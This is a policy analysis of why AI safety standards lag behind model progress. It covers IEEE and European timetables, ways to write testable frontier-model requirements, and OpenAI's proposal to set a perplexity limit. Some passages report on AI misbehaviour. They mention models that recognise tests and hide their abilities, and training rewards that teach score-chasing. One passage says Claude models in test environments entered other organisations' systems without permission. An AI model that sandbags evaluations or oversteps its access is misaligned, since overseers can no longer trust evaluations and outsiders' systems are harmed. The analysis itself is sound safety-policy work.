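IEEE publishes the dates it authorised each project and approved the final draft, and usually the publication date. The table lists eleven documents from the series, fastest first, with the number of months from authorisation to publication.

| Document | Subject | Authorised | Approved | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7014.1 | Simulated empathy in AI companions and assistants | 21 Mar 2024 | 12 Feb 2026 | 12 Jun 2026 | 27 |
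| IEEE 7010 | Effects on well-being | 15 Jun 2017 | 5 Mar 2020 | 1 May 2020 | 35 |
| IEEE 7007 | Shared concepts for ethical robotics | 18 May 2017 | 23 Sep 2021 | 12 Nov 2021 | 54 |
| IEEE 7005 | Employers' handling of staff data | 23 Mar 2017 | 23 Sep 2021 | 19 Nov 2021 | 56 |
| IEEE 7014 | Simulated empathy in general | 13 Jun 2019 | 20 May 2024 | 28 Jun 2024 | 61 |
| IEEE 7000 | Ethical values in design | 30 Jun 2016 | 16 Jun 2021 | 15 Sep 2021 | 63 |
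| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | 7 Dec 2016 | 8 Dec 2021 | 4 Mar 2022 | 63 |
| IEEE 7002 | Data privacy | 7 Dec 2016 | 9 Feb 2022 | 19 Apr 2022 | 64 |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | 15 Jun 2017 | 20 May 2024 | 5 Jul 2024 | 85 |
| IEEE 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Feb 2017 | 11 Dec 2024 | 24 Jan 2025 | 95 |
| IEEE 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | 6 Dec 2017 | 4 Nov 2025 | 20 Jan 2026 | 97 |

The median development time is 63 months, a little over five years. IEEE 7009 took seven years. IEEE authorised it three days after Google researchers posted the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

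IEEE's board first authorised IEEE 7003 in February 2017, according to a list of its decisions (IEEE, 2017), although IEEE's current record gives September 2023, which would make it a 16-month project. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, by the University of Nottingham group whose former researcher chaired the work, calls it a "7-year journey". The record for IEEE 7010 has the same problem, so its original date comes from the board's June 2017 list (IEEE, 2017). The publication date for IEEE 7014.1 comes from a shop's catalogue, mystandards.biz's *IEEE Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026).

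Nine of the eleven projects overran the four years that IEEE normally allows. The delays came during drafting and voting, since publication always followed approval within about four months.

The median leaves out unfinished projects. In March 2017, according to IEEE (2017), the board also authorised P7004, on data about children and students, and P7006, on AI agents that handle personal data. In January 2026, IEEE's portfolio of AI standards still listed P7004 as a project, along with P7008, on systems that nudge their users, but no longer listed P7006. Counting P7004 and P7008 as slower than everything in the table raises the median by less than a month.

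The two fastest documents are both "recommended practices", IEEE's term for documents that describe preferred methods. The other nine are full standards, which can contain requirements. Two cases are weak evidence, but participants probably argue less over advice than over requirements that a customer or regulator might later hold them to.

IEEE 7014.1 also had a head start because it extends IEEE 7014. Work on IEEE 7014 began in 2019, before general-purpose chatbots were widely available. By March 2024, two months before it approved that standard, IEEE had to authorise IEEE 7014.1 as a supplement for AI companions, assistants and agents. A committee that already has its basic concepts can evidently work much faster, though the supplement still took more than two years.

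P3395, IEEE's project on malicious use and rogue AI, was still unfinished in April 2026, 31 months after IEEE authorised it. If P3395 takes as long as the median project, IEEE will publish the standard in December 2028. The portfolio also listed P3419, on evaluating large language models, and P7018, on the security of generative models, as unfinished.

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months. Only two of the eleven IEEE documents took less than 36 months. The comparison may understate how long ISO takes, because its round figures look like planned timetables, while the IEEE figures include every delay.

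### Eight months of one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

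The change took eight months, about an eighth of the time the median IEEE project takes. Suppose a committee had started work in March 2026 on a rule requiring extra safety tests for any model that scored above 50%. Even on ISO's 18-month timetable, the rule would not appear until September 2027. The leading models had passed 50% by November 2026, so that threshold could no longer separate unusually capable models from ordinary ones, and the committee would have to start again with a harder test.

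This is a single, unrepresentative benchmark. Its designers looked for puzzles that people could solve and current models could not, so models had a lot of room to improve. The score also measures reasoning, not how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. It can show that a committee should avoid writing a particular test and score into a standard, but not that every part of a standard will become outdated equally fast.

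Some parts of IEEE 7001 have aged faster than others. A system can reach the standard's higher levels for users by explaining its own behaviour, which any chatbot will now attempt. The provisions for time-stamped logs remain useful because investigators need to know what a system did, however capable it is.

A standard can also become outdated because people start building a different kind of system. In that case, the number of years a project takes matters less than whether its basic assumptions still hold. Roberts and Ziosi point out that developers of many fairness standards had classifiers in mind, such as a program that accepts or rejects job applicants. An assessor can count how many men and women such a program accepts. But a language model that writes a reference for each applicant might give the men warmer adjectives, and no single count settles whether it treated everyone fairly.

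A slowly drafted standard can also stay active for years after publication. Under IEEE's ten-year rule, IEEE 7009 can remain active until 2034, 17 years after the board authorised the project. The committee can revise it earlier, but has to find volunteers and hold another ballot.

### How the European standards fell behind

The European delay matters more than IEEE's because companies were waiting for the standards to help them follow a law. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint AI committee, in 2021. The European Commission proposed the AI Act the same year, but legislators then changed it substantially, adding a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The final text appeared in July 2024, so the committee had only a draft law to work from for about three years.

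The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC announced emergency measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026. They let drafts skip the formal vote and asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The drafts still ran late. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging was due to go out for enquiry in February 2025 but did so in May 2026, 15 months late. The entry gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft reached the same stage eight months late, with publication planned for January 2027.

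The EU responded by changing the law. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved both deadlines, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* sets beside the old ones:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

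Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment attributes the postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready. A slow committee therefore cannot hold up the law indefinitely, but companies could have legal duties and no agreed way to show they meet them.

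The schedule for the logging standard already leaves companies little time to apply it. The EU recognised EN 18286, the quality management standard, about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and recognition takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before 2 December. Another delay of the kind the project has already had would leave them no time.

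Some effects of the postponement will continue after the new date. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.) The company that ranks job applicants could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules as long as it does not significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, software launched that month would have been covered from the start.

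Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development. The work is less advanced than this count suggests. Three of the five published documents the site names are technical reports, which provide information but don't set requirements. A fourth, EN 18274, covers the skills of professional AI ethicists. CEN-CENELEC describe the fifth, EN 18286, as one part of a broader suite for high-risk systems. The parts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity are still drafts.

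### What faster procedures cost

The European emergency measures save time by involving fewer people in drafting and deferring corrections. CEN and CENELEC point out that working groups see each draft before the enquiry and that all national members can still comment. But limiting drafting to experts who are already active will favour organisations that could afford to take part from the beginning. Deferring corrections also means that companies can end up relying on a first version with a known fault. JTC 21 had time to argue over ISO/IEC 42001's definition of risk, which a faster procedure might have let through.

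ISO can also publish a technical specification when experts have not yet reached the agreement needed for a full standard. Because a specification requires less agreement, a regulator or judge has less reason to treat it as settled good practice. It can still be out of date when published. Roberts and Ziosi cite ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 specification on unwanted bias, which does not focus on language models although they were already the most prominent form of AI.

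Standards bodies can also adopt a text that someone else has written. ISO and IEC's Publicly Available Specification procedure lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, and their fast-track procedure shortens the normal stages. Roberts and Ziosi warn that both procedures are still slow compared with AI development, reduce scrutiny, and increase the risk of corporate capture. For example, if five developers wrote and submitted a test of hacking ability, national committees would receive a finished text in which the developers had already chosen what to measure. The committees could object, but they would have missed the early discussions, when those choices were easiest to change.

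The risk of adopting another body's standard depends on how that body developed it. IEEE 7000 became a joint IEEE, ISO and IEC standard in 2022, the year after IEEE published it. IEEE had already put it to a ballot that limited each interest group's representation, so ISO and IEC were not relying on a text that one industry had approved alone. Adoption can spread an existing standard quickly, but it doesn't shorten the work of developing one, which took IEEE five years in this case.

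NIST's "zero drafts" address that problem by giving a committee a complete text to start from that the public has already commented on. This targets the right stage, because most of the delay in the IEEE projects came before approval. It could also bring in people who have time to comment once but not to attend meetings for years. Roberts and Ziosi say the scheme is partly meant to speed up the process, but they don't give a measurement of the time saved.

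A zero draft gives its authors considerable influence over the structure of the final text, even if the committee can change every sentence. NIST decides which comments to accept before the committee sees the draft, and other countries may see the result as an American proposal. The committee could reduce this problem by asking for the rejected comments, but reading them would take up some of the time the draft saved.

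Most committees lack staff who regularly test advanced models, but government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, can contribute them. Roberts and Ziosi find that the institutes and industry consortia work faster than formal standards bodies and more closely with AI companies. Close contact gives them access to models and technical knowledge, but can make them reluctant to publish a test that embarrasses a company whose cooperation they need. An institute also answers to its own government, and countries without their own institute have no vote on its methods.

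The institutes appear to have weak links with formal standards bodies. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, both have formal liaisons with the ISO and IEC committees on AI. Roberts and Ziosi recommend closer ties with the institutes too. Without them, an institute could spend a year improving a test while a committee separately drafts a weaker one.

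### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses to the problem of speed. One was to let newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for the internet after ISO's own standards won little support. They rejected this because companies needed common internet standards to connect their networks, whereas AI safety standards mostly protect other people. Formal bodies already have links to governments and certification schemes, which can provide some of the pressure to adopt safety standards that companies would otherwise lack.

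They also rejected relying on the faster procedures, which would weaken the careful consensus that gives a formal standard its authority and would probably still be slower than a consortium or safety institute.

One proposal is to divide the work. Formal bodies would standardise "trailing-edge" matters, on which experts largely agree, and quicker partners would handle "leading-edge" technical questions. ISO has moved in this direction since the 1990s. A standard for a shipping container can specify its dimensions and strength, and a manufacturer needs little else. For a frontier AI model, a formal standard might require the developer to test for hacking ability before release, keep the results and name the person who decides whether to release it. A separate institute would publish the current test and replace it when it no longer suited newer models, without another five-year standards project.

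This would work well for rules about logs, incident records and responsibility. It would also make P3395's task more achievable, since IEEE could write the procedure for dealing with dangerous behaviour and leave the individual tests to others. But whoever chooses the test would partly control how strict the standard is. If a consortium replaced a difficult hacking test with an easy one, developers could comply more easily even though nobody had voted to relax the standard. The standard would at least need to specify who may change the test and require them to publish their reasons.

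A more serious objection is that the gravest risks may appear first where experts do not yet agree. Roberts and Ziosi based their proposal on a study of fairness, a relatively mature subject. Biased software can do great harm, but usually over many decisions, which researchers can study while a committee works. The boiler code also followed decades of explosions that showed engineers what went wrong. If a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a committee that waited for comparable experience might not act until after an attack.

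The proposed division would also leave these risks to organisations with limited power. A consortium depends on its members, and a safety institute may have no authority to stop a release. Formal standards, which have certificates and legal recognition, would mostly cover problems that people already understand.

A standard published in December 2028 cannot prevent misuse of a model released in 2026, so returning the urgent questions to a slow committee would not solve this problem. It would be better to give the faster body some legal backing and to write general rules that also cover unfamiliar dangers. For example, a standard could require developers to postpone a release whenever a test reveals a dangerous ability that their safety plan did not cover. Experts could agree on that procedure without agreeing on which ability will appear next.

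For general-purpose models, the EU relied on a code of practice, published in July 2025, instead of waiting for a harmonised standard. The legal duties began to apply the following month, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, according to Legal 500. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules but did not change those dates. Frontier developers therefore had legal duties and written guidance while makers of recruitment software were still waiting for most of their standards.

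## Can the safety of a frontier model be written as a testable requirement?

If a committee requires developers to test for hacking ability, someone still has to decide which result makes a model safe enough to release. An engineer can calculate a boiler's highest safe pressure from the strength and thickness of its steel. IEEE 7001 grades transparency by whether a system has particular features, such as an event log. Nobody has a comparable formula or list of features for determining whether a frontier model is safe.

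A committee can write three kinds of requirement. A process requirement specifies what the developer must do, such as assess a risk. A performance requirement sets a measurable limit that the model must stay within. Under an evidence requirement, the developer must persuade a reviewer that the model is safe, but can choose how to argue the case.

### Three clauses on cyberattacks

Suppose a committee wants to reduce the danger that a new model helps criminals break into hospitals. Its process clause might read:

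> Before release, the developer shall assess the risk that the model helps people carry out cyberattacks, record the result, and have a named senior manager approve the release.

If a clause requires only a signed risk assessment, an auditor could check compliance in an afternoon. But the developer could hold one meeting, try a handful of prompts, record that the risk is acceptable and get the signature. It would comply even if the model could take over a hospital's network, because the clause doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be or which findings should stop the release.

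A performance clause would give a clearer answer:

> With its safeguards on, the model shall complete no more than 10 of the 100 tasks in hacking test T, with one attempt at each task.

If a model has an 8% chance of completing each of the 100 tasks, it will usually score about 8 and pass. But if a criminal makes ten independent attempts at each task, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, so the same model would complete about 57 of them. The criminal might also get around the safeguards or give the model better tools than the tester did. And a developer who knew the tasks could train the model to refuse them but still help with similar ones.

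An evidence clause could take account of such differences between the test and real attacks:

> The developer shall give an independent reviewer a written argument, with evidence, that releasing the model will not materially increase successful cyberattacks, and shall wait for the reviewer's acceptance.

Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. It can cover things that hacking tests don't measure, such as how quickly the developer bans attackers. But the developer could present ten sound experiments with amateur hackers and leave out how much the model would help an experienced gang. A reviewer with little time and no tests of their own might accept the case.

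A recent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows another difficulty with evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

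Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. But they know they are doing so, because METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evidence clause could give every reviewer this right of disclosure.

### Developers' frameworks and international standards

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies describing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, which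 makes vague wording a bigger problem.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five of the most established safety frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with international standards on managing risk. The standards included ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and ISO 14971 for medical devices.

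The two sets of documents agree on the outline. An organisation should put someone in charge, analyse its risks, compare the results with criteria, reduce the risks that are too high and keep its arrangements up to date. They differ in what they add to this outline:

| Step | Company frameworks | International standards | What Ziosi and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | Name a person or committee, but mostly leave resources unclear | Hold top management accountable and require enough resources | Do the latter, and separate managers from those who oversee them |
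| Finding risks | Start from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and hacking | Require a broad search, with little guidance specific to frontier AI | Explain how the search will find new risks |
| Setting limits | Describe a dangerous capability, usually without justifying the threshold | Tie limits to the likelihood and severity of harm | Justify each threshold and link it to both |
| Analysing risks | Rely mainly on model tests; some use early warning signs to trigger closer study | Recommend several methods, but rarely include such triggers | Combine methods and define the triggers |
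| Reducing risks | List specific safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release | Require a justified plan and a check of the remaining risk | Match safeguards to risk levels and show that they work |

The frameworks also include measures that the general standards lack, such as stress tests by outsiders and channels for reporting serious incidents. ISO and IEC wrote their standards for systems with a known purpose, so a developer of a general-purpose model has to work out the "intended use" before applying them.

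The biggest gap in the frameworks is that they don't make clear how much danger a test result represents. If a model scores 5% on one hacking test, 12% on another and 40% on a third, a reader often can't tell from the framework whether it has crossed the threshold. It's also unclear whether a given level for biological weapons represents as much danger as the same level for hacking. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered only risks that were measurable and met other conditions. Requiring measurability is understandable, since a company can't apply a numerical threshold without a measurement, but it could exclude a serious danger simply because nobody had built a test for it.

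ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards, calls for evaluating risk before and after adding safeguards. Microsoft's framework does this, but Ziosi and colleagues found the practice less common elsewhere. Evaluating risk without safeguards matters for hacking because it shows what a criminal could do after getting around them.

Aviation has a much more precise limit than the companies' thresholds, which mostly describe a catastrophe or the ability that might cause it. Failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

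AI developers would struggle to use a figure like aviation's. Suppose a standard allowed a model to cause no more than one additional deadly attack on a hospital per decade. To apply the limit, a developer would have to estimate how many criminals would use the model, how many would succeed, and how well hospitals would respond. If three experts estimated 0.1, 1 and 10 attacks, the developer couldn't use the limit to decide whether to release the model.

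In its comments on NIST's draft guidance for powerful models, the research organisation GovAI opposed basing release decisions on this kind of comparison and wanted NIST to allow capability thresholds as well. Such thresholds can be combined with what Ziosi and colleagues recommend. A committee could use rough estimates of likelihood and severity to choose a capability threshold and explain the choice, then have developers test for the capability. The explanation would help a later committee decide whether the threshold was still sensible.

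### The two projects closest to a frontier standard

ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee, SC 42, is working on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document about how to test generative AI. It covers benchmarking, which scores a system against fixed criteria, and red teaming, a structured attempt to make a system fail. Singapore proposed the document to make test results easier to reproduce and compare across organisations and countries, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

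The project is at an early stage. The German standards body DIN gives its starting date as 12 September 2025 in its entry for the project, *Artificial intelligence*. The subcommittee considered the project at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026. ISO lists it as newly registered, although the working group has prepared a draft. It is due to become a technical specification, not a full standard.

The specification proposed in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* will explain how to measure safety but won't set a pass mark or specific numbers such as a minimum count of prompts. This makes results hard to compare. If a model's safeguard fails on one prompt in 1,000, a tester who tries 50 independent prompts has a 5% chance of finding a failure, while one who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. Both could follow the specification, and the first would probably report no failures. A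 fixed minimum would also be a problem, because the right number depends on the product and on how rare failures need to be. The specification could still require testers to publish the number of prompts they used and the lowest failure rate they could reliably have detected.

The specification also covers only some of the risks. It applies to systems that take and produce text, and its red teaming is limited to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. It includes code generation, but it is less clear how useful it will be for testing an agent that spends hours breaking into a network.

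James Gealy of SaferAI, the non-profit that also tested GLM-5.2, edits the specification. He co-wrote the comparison with Ziosi and co-edits the European risk management standard, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He also leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Having the same person work on several documents should make it easier to keep them consistent, but it also suggests that few specialists are doing the work. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, is contributing its experience of designing tests and keeping them relevant. Two other standards in the series already cite its benchmarks as examples.

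The American project, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, deals with frontier models more directly. It belongs to INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a June notice from ANSI, which accredits US standards developers, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part. The project covers the whole process of managing risks to public safety and security, including cyberattacks and biological threats. Its working number, INCITS 594-202x, leaves the year of publication open.

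The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, supports the project. Its director moderated a discussion of the subject at a conference that July, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the conference were still dealing with basic questions. They discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out who might misuse a model and how) could substitute for data that doesn't exist yet, how to write a standard abstract enough to last, and how to assess systems that keep changing.

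An abstract standard would last longer, but developers could more easily satisfy it without making a model safer. If the INCITS framework only required "appropriate" thresholds and threat models, it would have the same weakness as the process clause above. To avoid this, the committee could require developers to publish each threshold, the reason for it and the result that would stop a release.

NIST is also helping to draft standards for testing AI. One of the six task groups in its AI consortium is writing preliminary "zero drafts" of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, asked NIST in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) to highlight how difficult it is to specify what general-purpose models can do and what risks they pose. The difficulty is real, but the Forum's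 members would also benefit from a loosely worded standard.

### Right once and right every time

Even a simple ability can be hard to measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, so the researchers could check whether a model that answered one correctly could also answer close variants.

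The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Occasional random errors would produce much of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). Some of the other models did far worse. Across all 18, the gap between the rate of answering at least one question in a family correctly and the rate of answering the whole family correctly ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

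The benchmark doesn't test safety, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which has little to do with hacking. A safety requirement also has to specify which kind of success counts. An average score can make a safeguard look better than it is, because a safeguard needs to work every time. When testing for a dangerous ability, which may need to work only once, a tester should give the model many attempts and count any success. The performance clause above allowed one attempt at each task, so it didn't measure whether the model succeeds every time or whether it succeeds at least once in many attempts.

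The researchers published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) also invites people to contribute new questions to keep the test useful as models improve.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The average of the negative logarithms is

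(ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 2) / 3 = 0.92

This average is the log-perplexity, or loss. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.5, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among two or three equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower both the loss and the perplexity.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models showed strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the score fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

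That uncertainty is the best argument for the proposal, because a fall in perplexity might warn of an ability nobody has thought to test for, whereas a hacking test can detect only hacking. Benchmarks also become too easy, but OpenAI has used perplexity to track several generations of models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a minimum perplexity and stay above it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

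In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures too. He called the measure an excellent research tool but argued that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, developers reward the model for completing tasks, which can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

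IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. thezvi likewise points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Pachocki had conceded this weakness and the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also raised the problem of comparison.

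Kaplan also warned that a limit would make the measure easier to game, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A developer could stay above the limit by leaving out training text that resembles the test data, which would worsen the score without making the model much less capable at other work. Pachocki notes that OpenAI's choice of training data also made code a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

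The limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan acknowledged that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes those scores harder to trust.

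### Combining imperfect measures

These objections count against using perplexity alone. A rule requiring closer review of any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have flagged both GPT-4.5 and o3 in the table above. The thresholds are easy to choose with hindsight, but the example shows how one measure can flag a model that another misses.

If three tests each miss 30% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. Using all three also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, at least one will flag 27% of them. That may be acceptable when a flag leads to a closer review, but much less so when it automatically blocks a release.

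The calculation fails if the tests share a weakness. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities might pass all three, however many questions they contain. Combining different kinds of evidence therefore helps. Kaplan suggests capability benchmarks run after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and external auditors based inside the company. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor, to allow time to find problems the tests missed.

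Imprecise measures can still show a trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, an estimate of the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% that October. The two measures differ on the date and size of the change, but both indicate that progress accelerated. A requirement to test more often when progress speeds up could rely on these measures.

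A safety requirement with an exact cut-off could not be tested reliably. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) a score of about 154 on its index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Nobody could say with confidence whether the model exceeded a limit of 155. Cut-offs also need regular revision. On MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020, leading models' scores rose from 43.9% that year to about 90% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would mainly suggest cheating.

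A better clause on cyberattacks could draw on all of this. An outside tester would give the model private hacking tasks, with many attempts at each, both with and without safeguards. The developer would have to submit a safety case if the tester found a high score or a large fall in perplexity, or if there was evidence of real misuse. The reviewer would publish a decision and disclose whether it depended on redacted evidence. A signature after one meeting would no longer be enough, though a dangerous model could still meet the clause if it hid its abilities and the reviewer missed the signs. Someone would also have to pay the tester and replace the tasks once leading models had solved most of them.

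## Would a new body backed by AI companies do better?

Testing frontier models takes skilled staff, a lot of computing power and a steady supply of new tests. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would provide all three, funded mostly by the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a version of it. Their body could probably work much faster than IEEE and examine models that IEEE never sees. But it would start without the federal oversight Hassabis wanted, so it would have little power over a developer that rejected its findings.

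### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis called for a federally overseen body whose board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be working by the end of 2026.

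The body would choose benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Any organisation with such a model would count as a frontier laboratory, whatever its country and whether or not it published the weights. Frontier laboratories would share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test the models for hacking ability, biological threats and signs of deception. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

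The review would be voluntary at first. If testers found, days before a planned release, that a model could take over a hospital's network, the developer could still release it on time. In a later stage, the review would be mandatory, and the developer could not deploy the model in the US until it passed.

Hassabis wants the mandatory stage to follow quickly once the tests prove effective, but he does not say who would decide whether they had. An agreement among the companies would not bind a developer that refused to sign, so the mandatory stage would probably require Congress to pass a law.

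The body could change the tests themselves perhaps every quarter, and it would eventually write private ones that developers could not train on. This schedule suits frontier models far better than IEEE's does. A body with quarterly updates could have replaced its tests twice in the time the best score on ARC-AGI-3 took to rise from under 1% to 79%.

A 30-day review window just before release can still come too late, because a model may break out during its developer's earlier tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models in test environments entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

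### Where FINRA gets its powers

Hassabis's model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation funded by the industry. It writes rules of conduct for its members, registers brokers, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules.

Companies can agree by contract to pay fees, follow common rules, admit inspectors and even accept fines, but a company that dislikes an inspector's report can leave.

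A brokerage firm cannot easily leave FINRA, because US securities law requires almost every firm that trades for the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. If FINRA suspects that a firm has overcharged its clients, it can demand the firm's records. A firm that refuses can be expelled, and an expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public, so the penalty *p* can be the firm's whole income.

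The law also limits FINRA, which must file its rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. A firm it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body with legal power to keep an AI model off the market might need the same kind of review.

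Even with these powers, FINRA has missed major frauds. It examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his Ponzi scheme, which he ran through an advisory business largely outside its authority. An AI body would face a similar problem if a dangerous model fell just short of its definition of "frontier".

### Amodei's alternative

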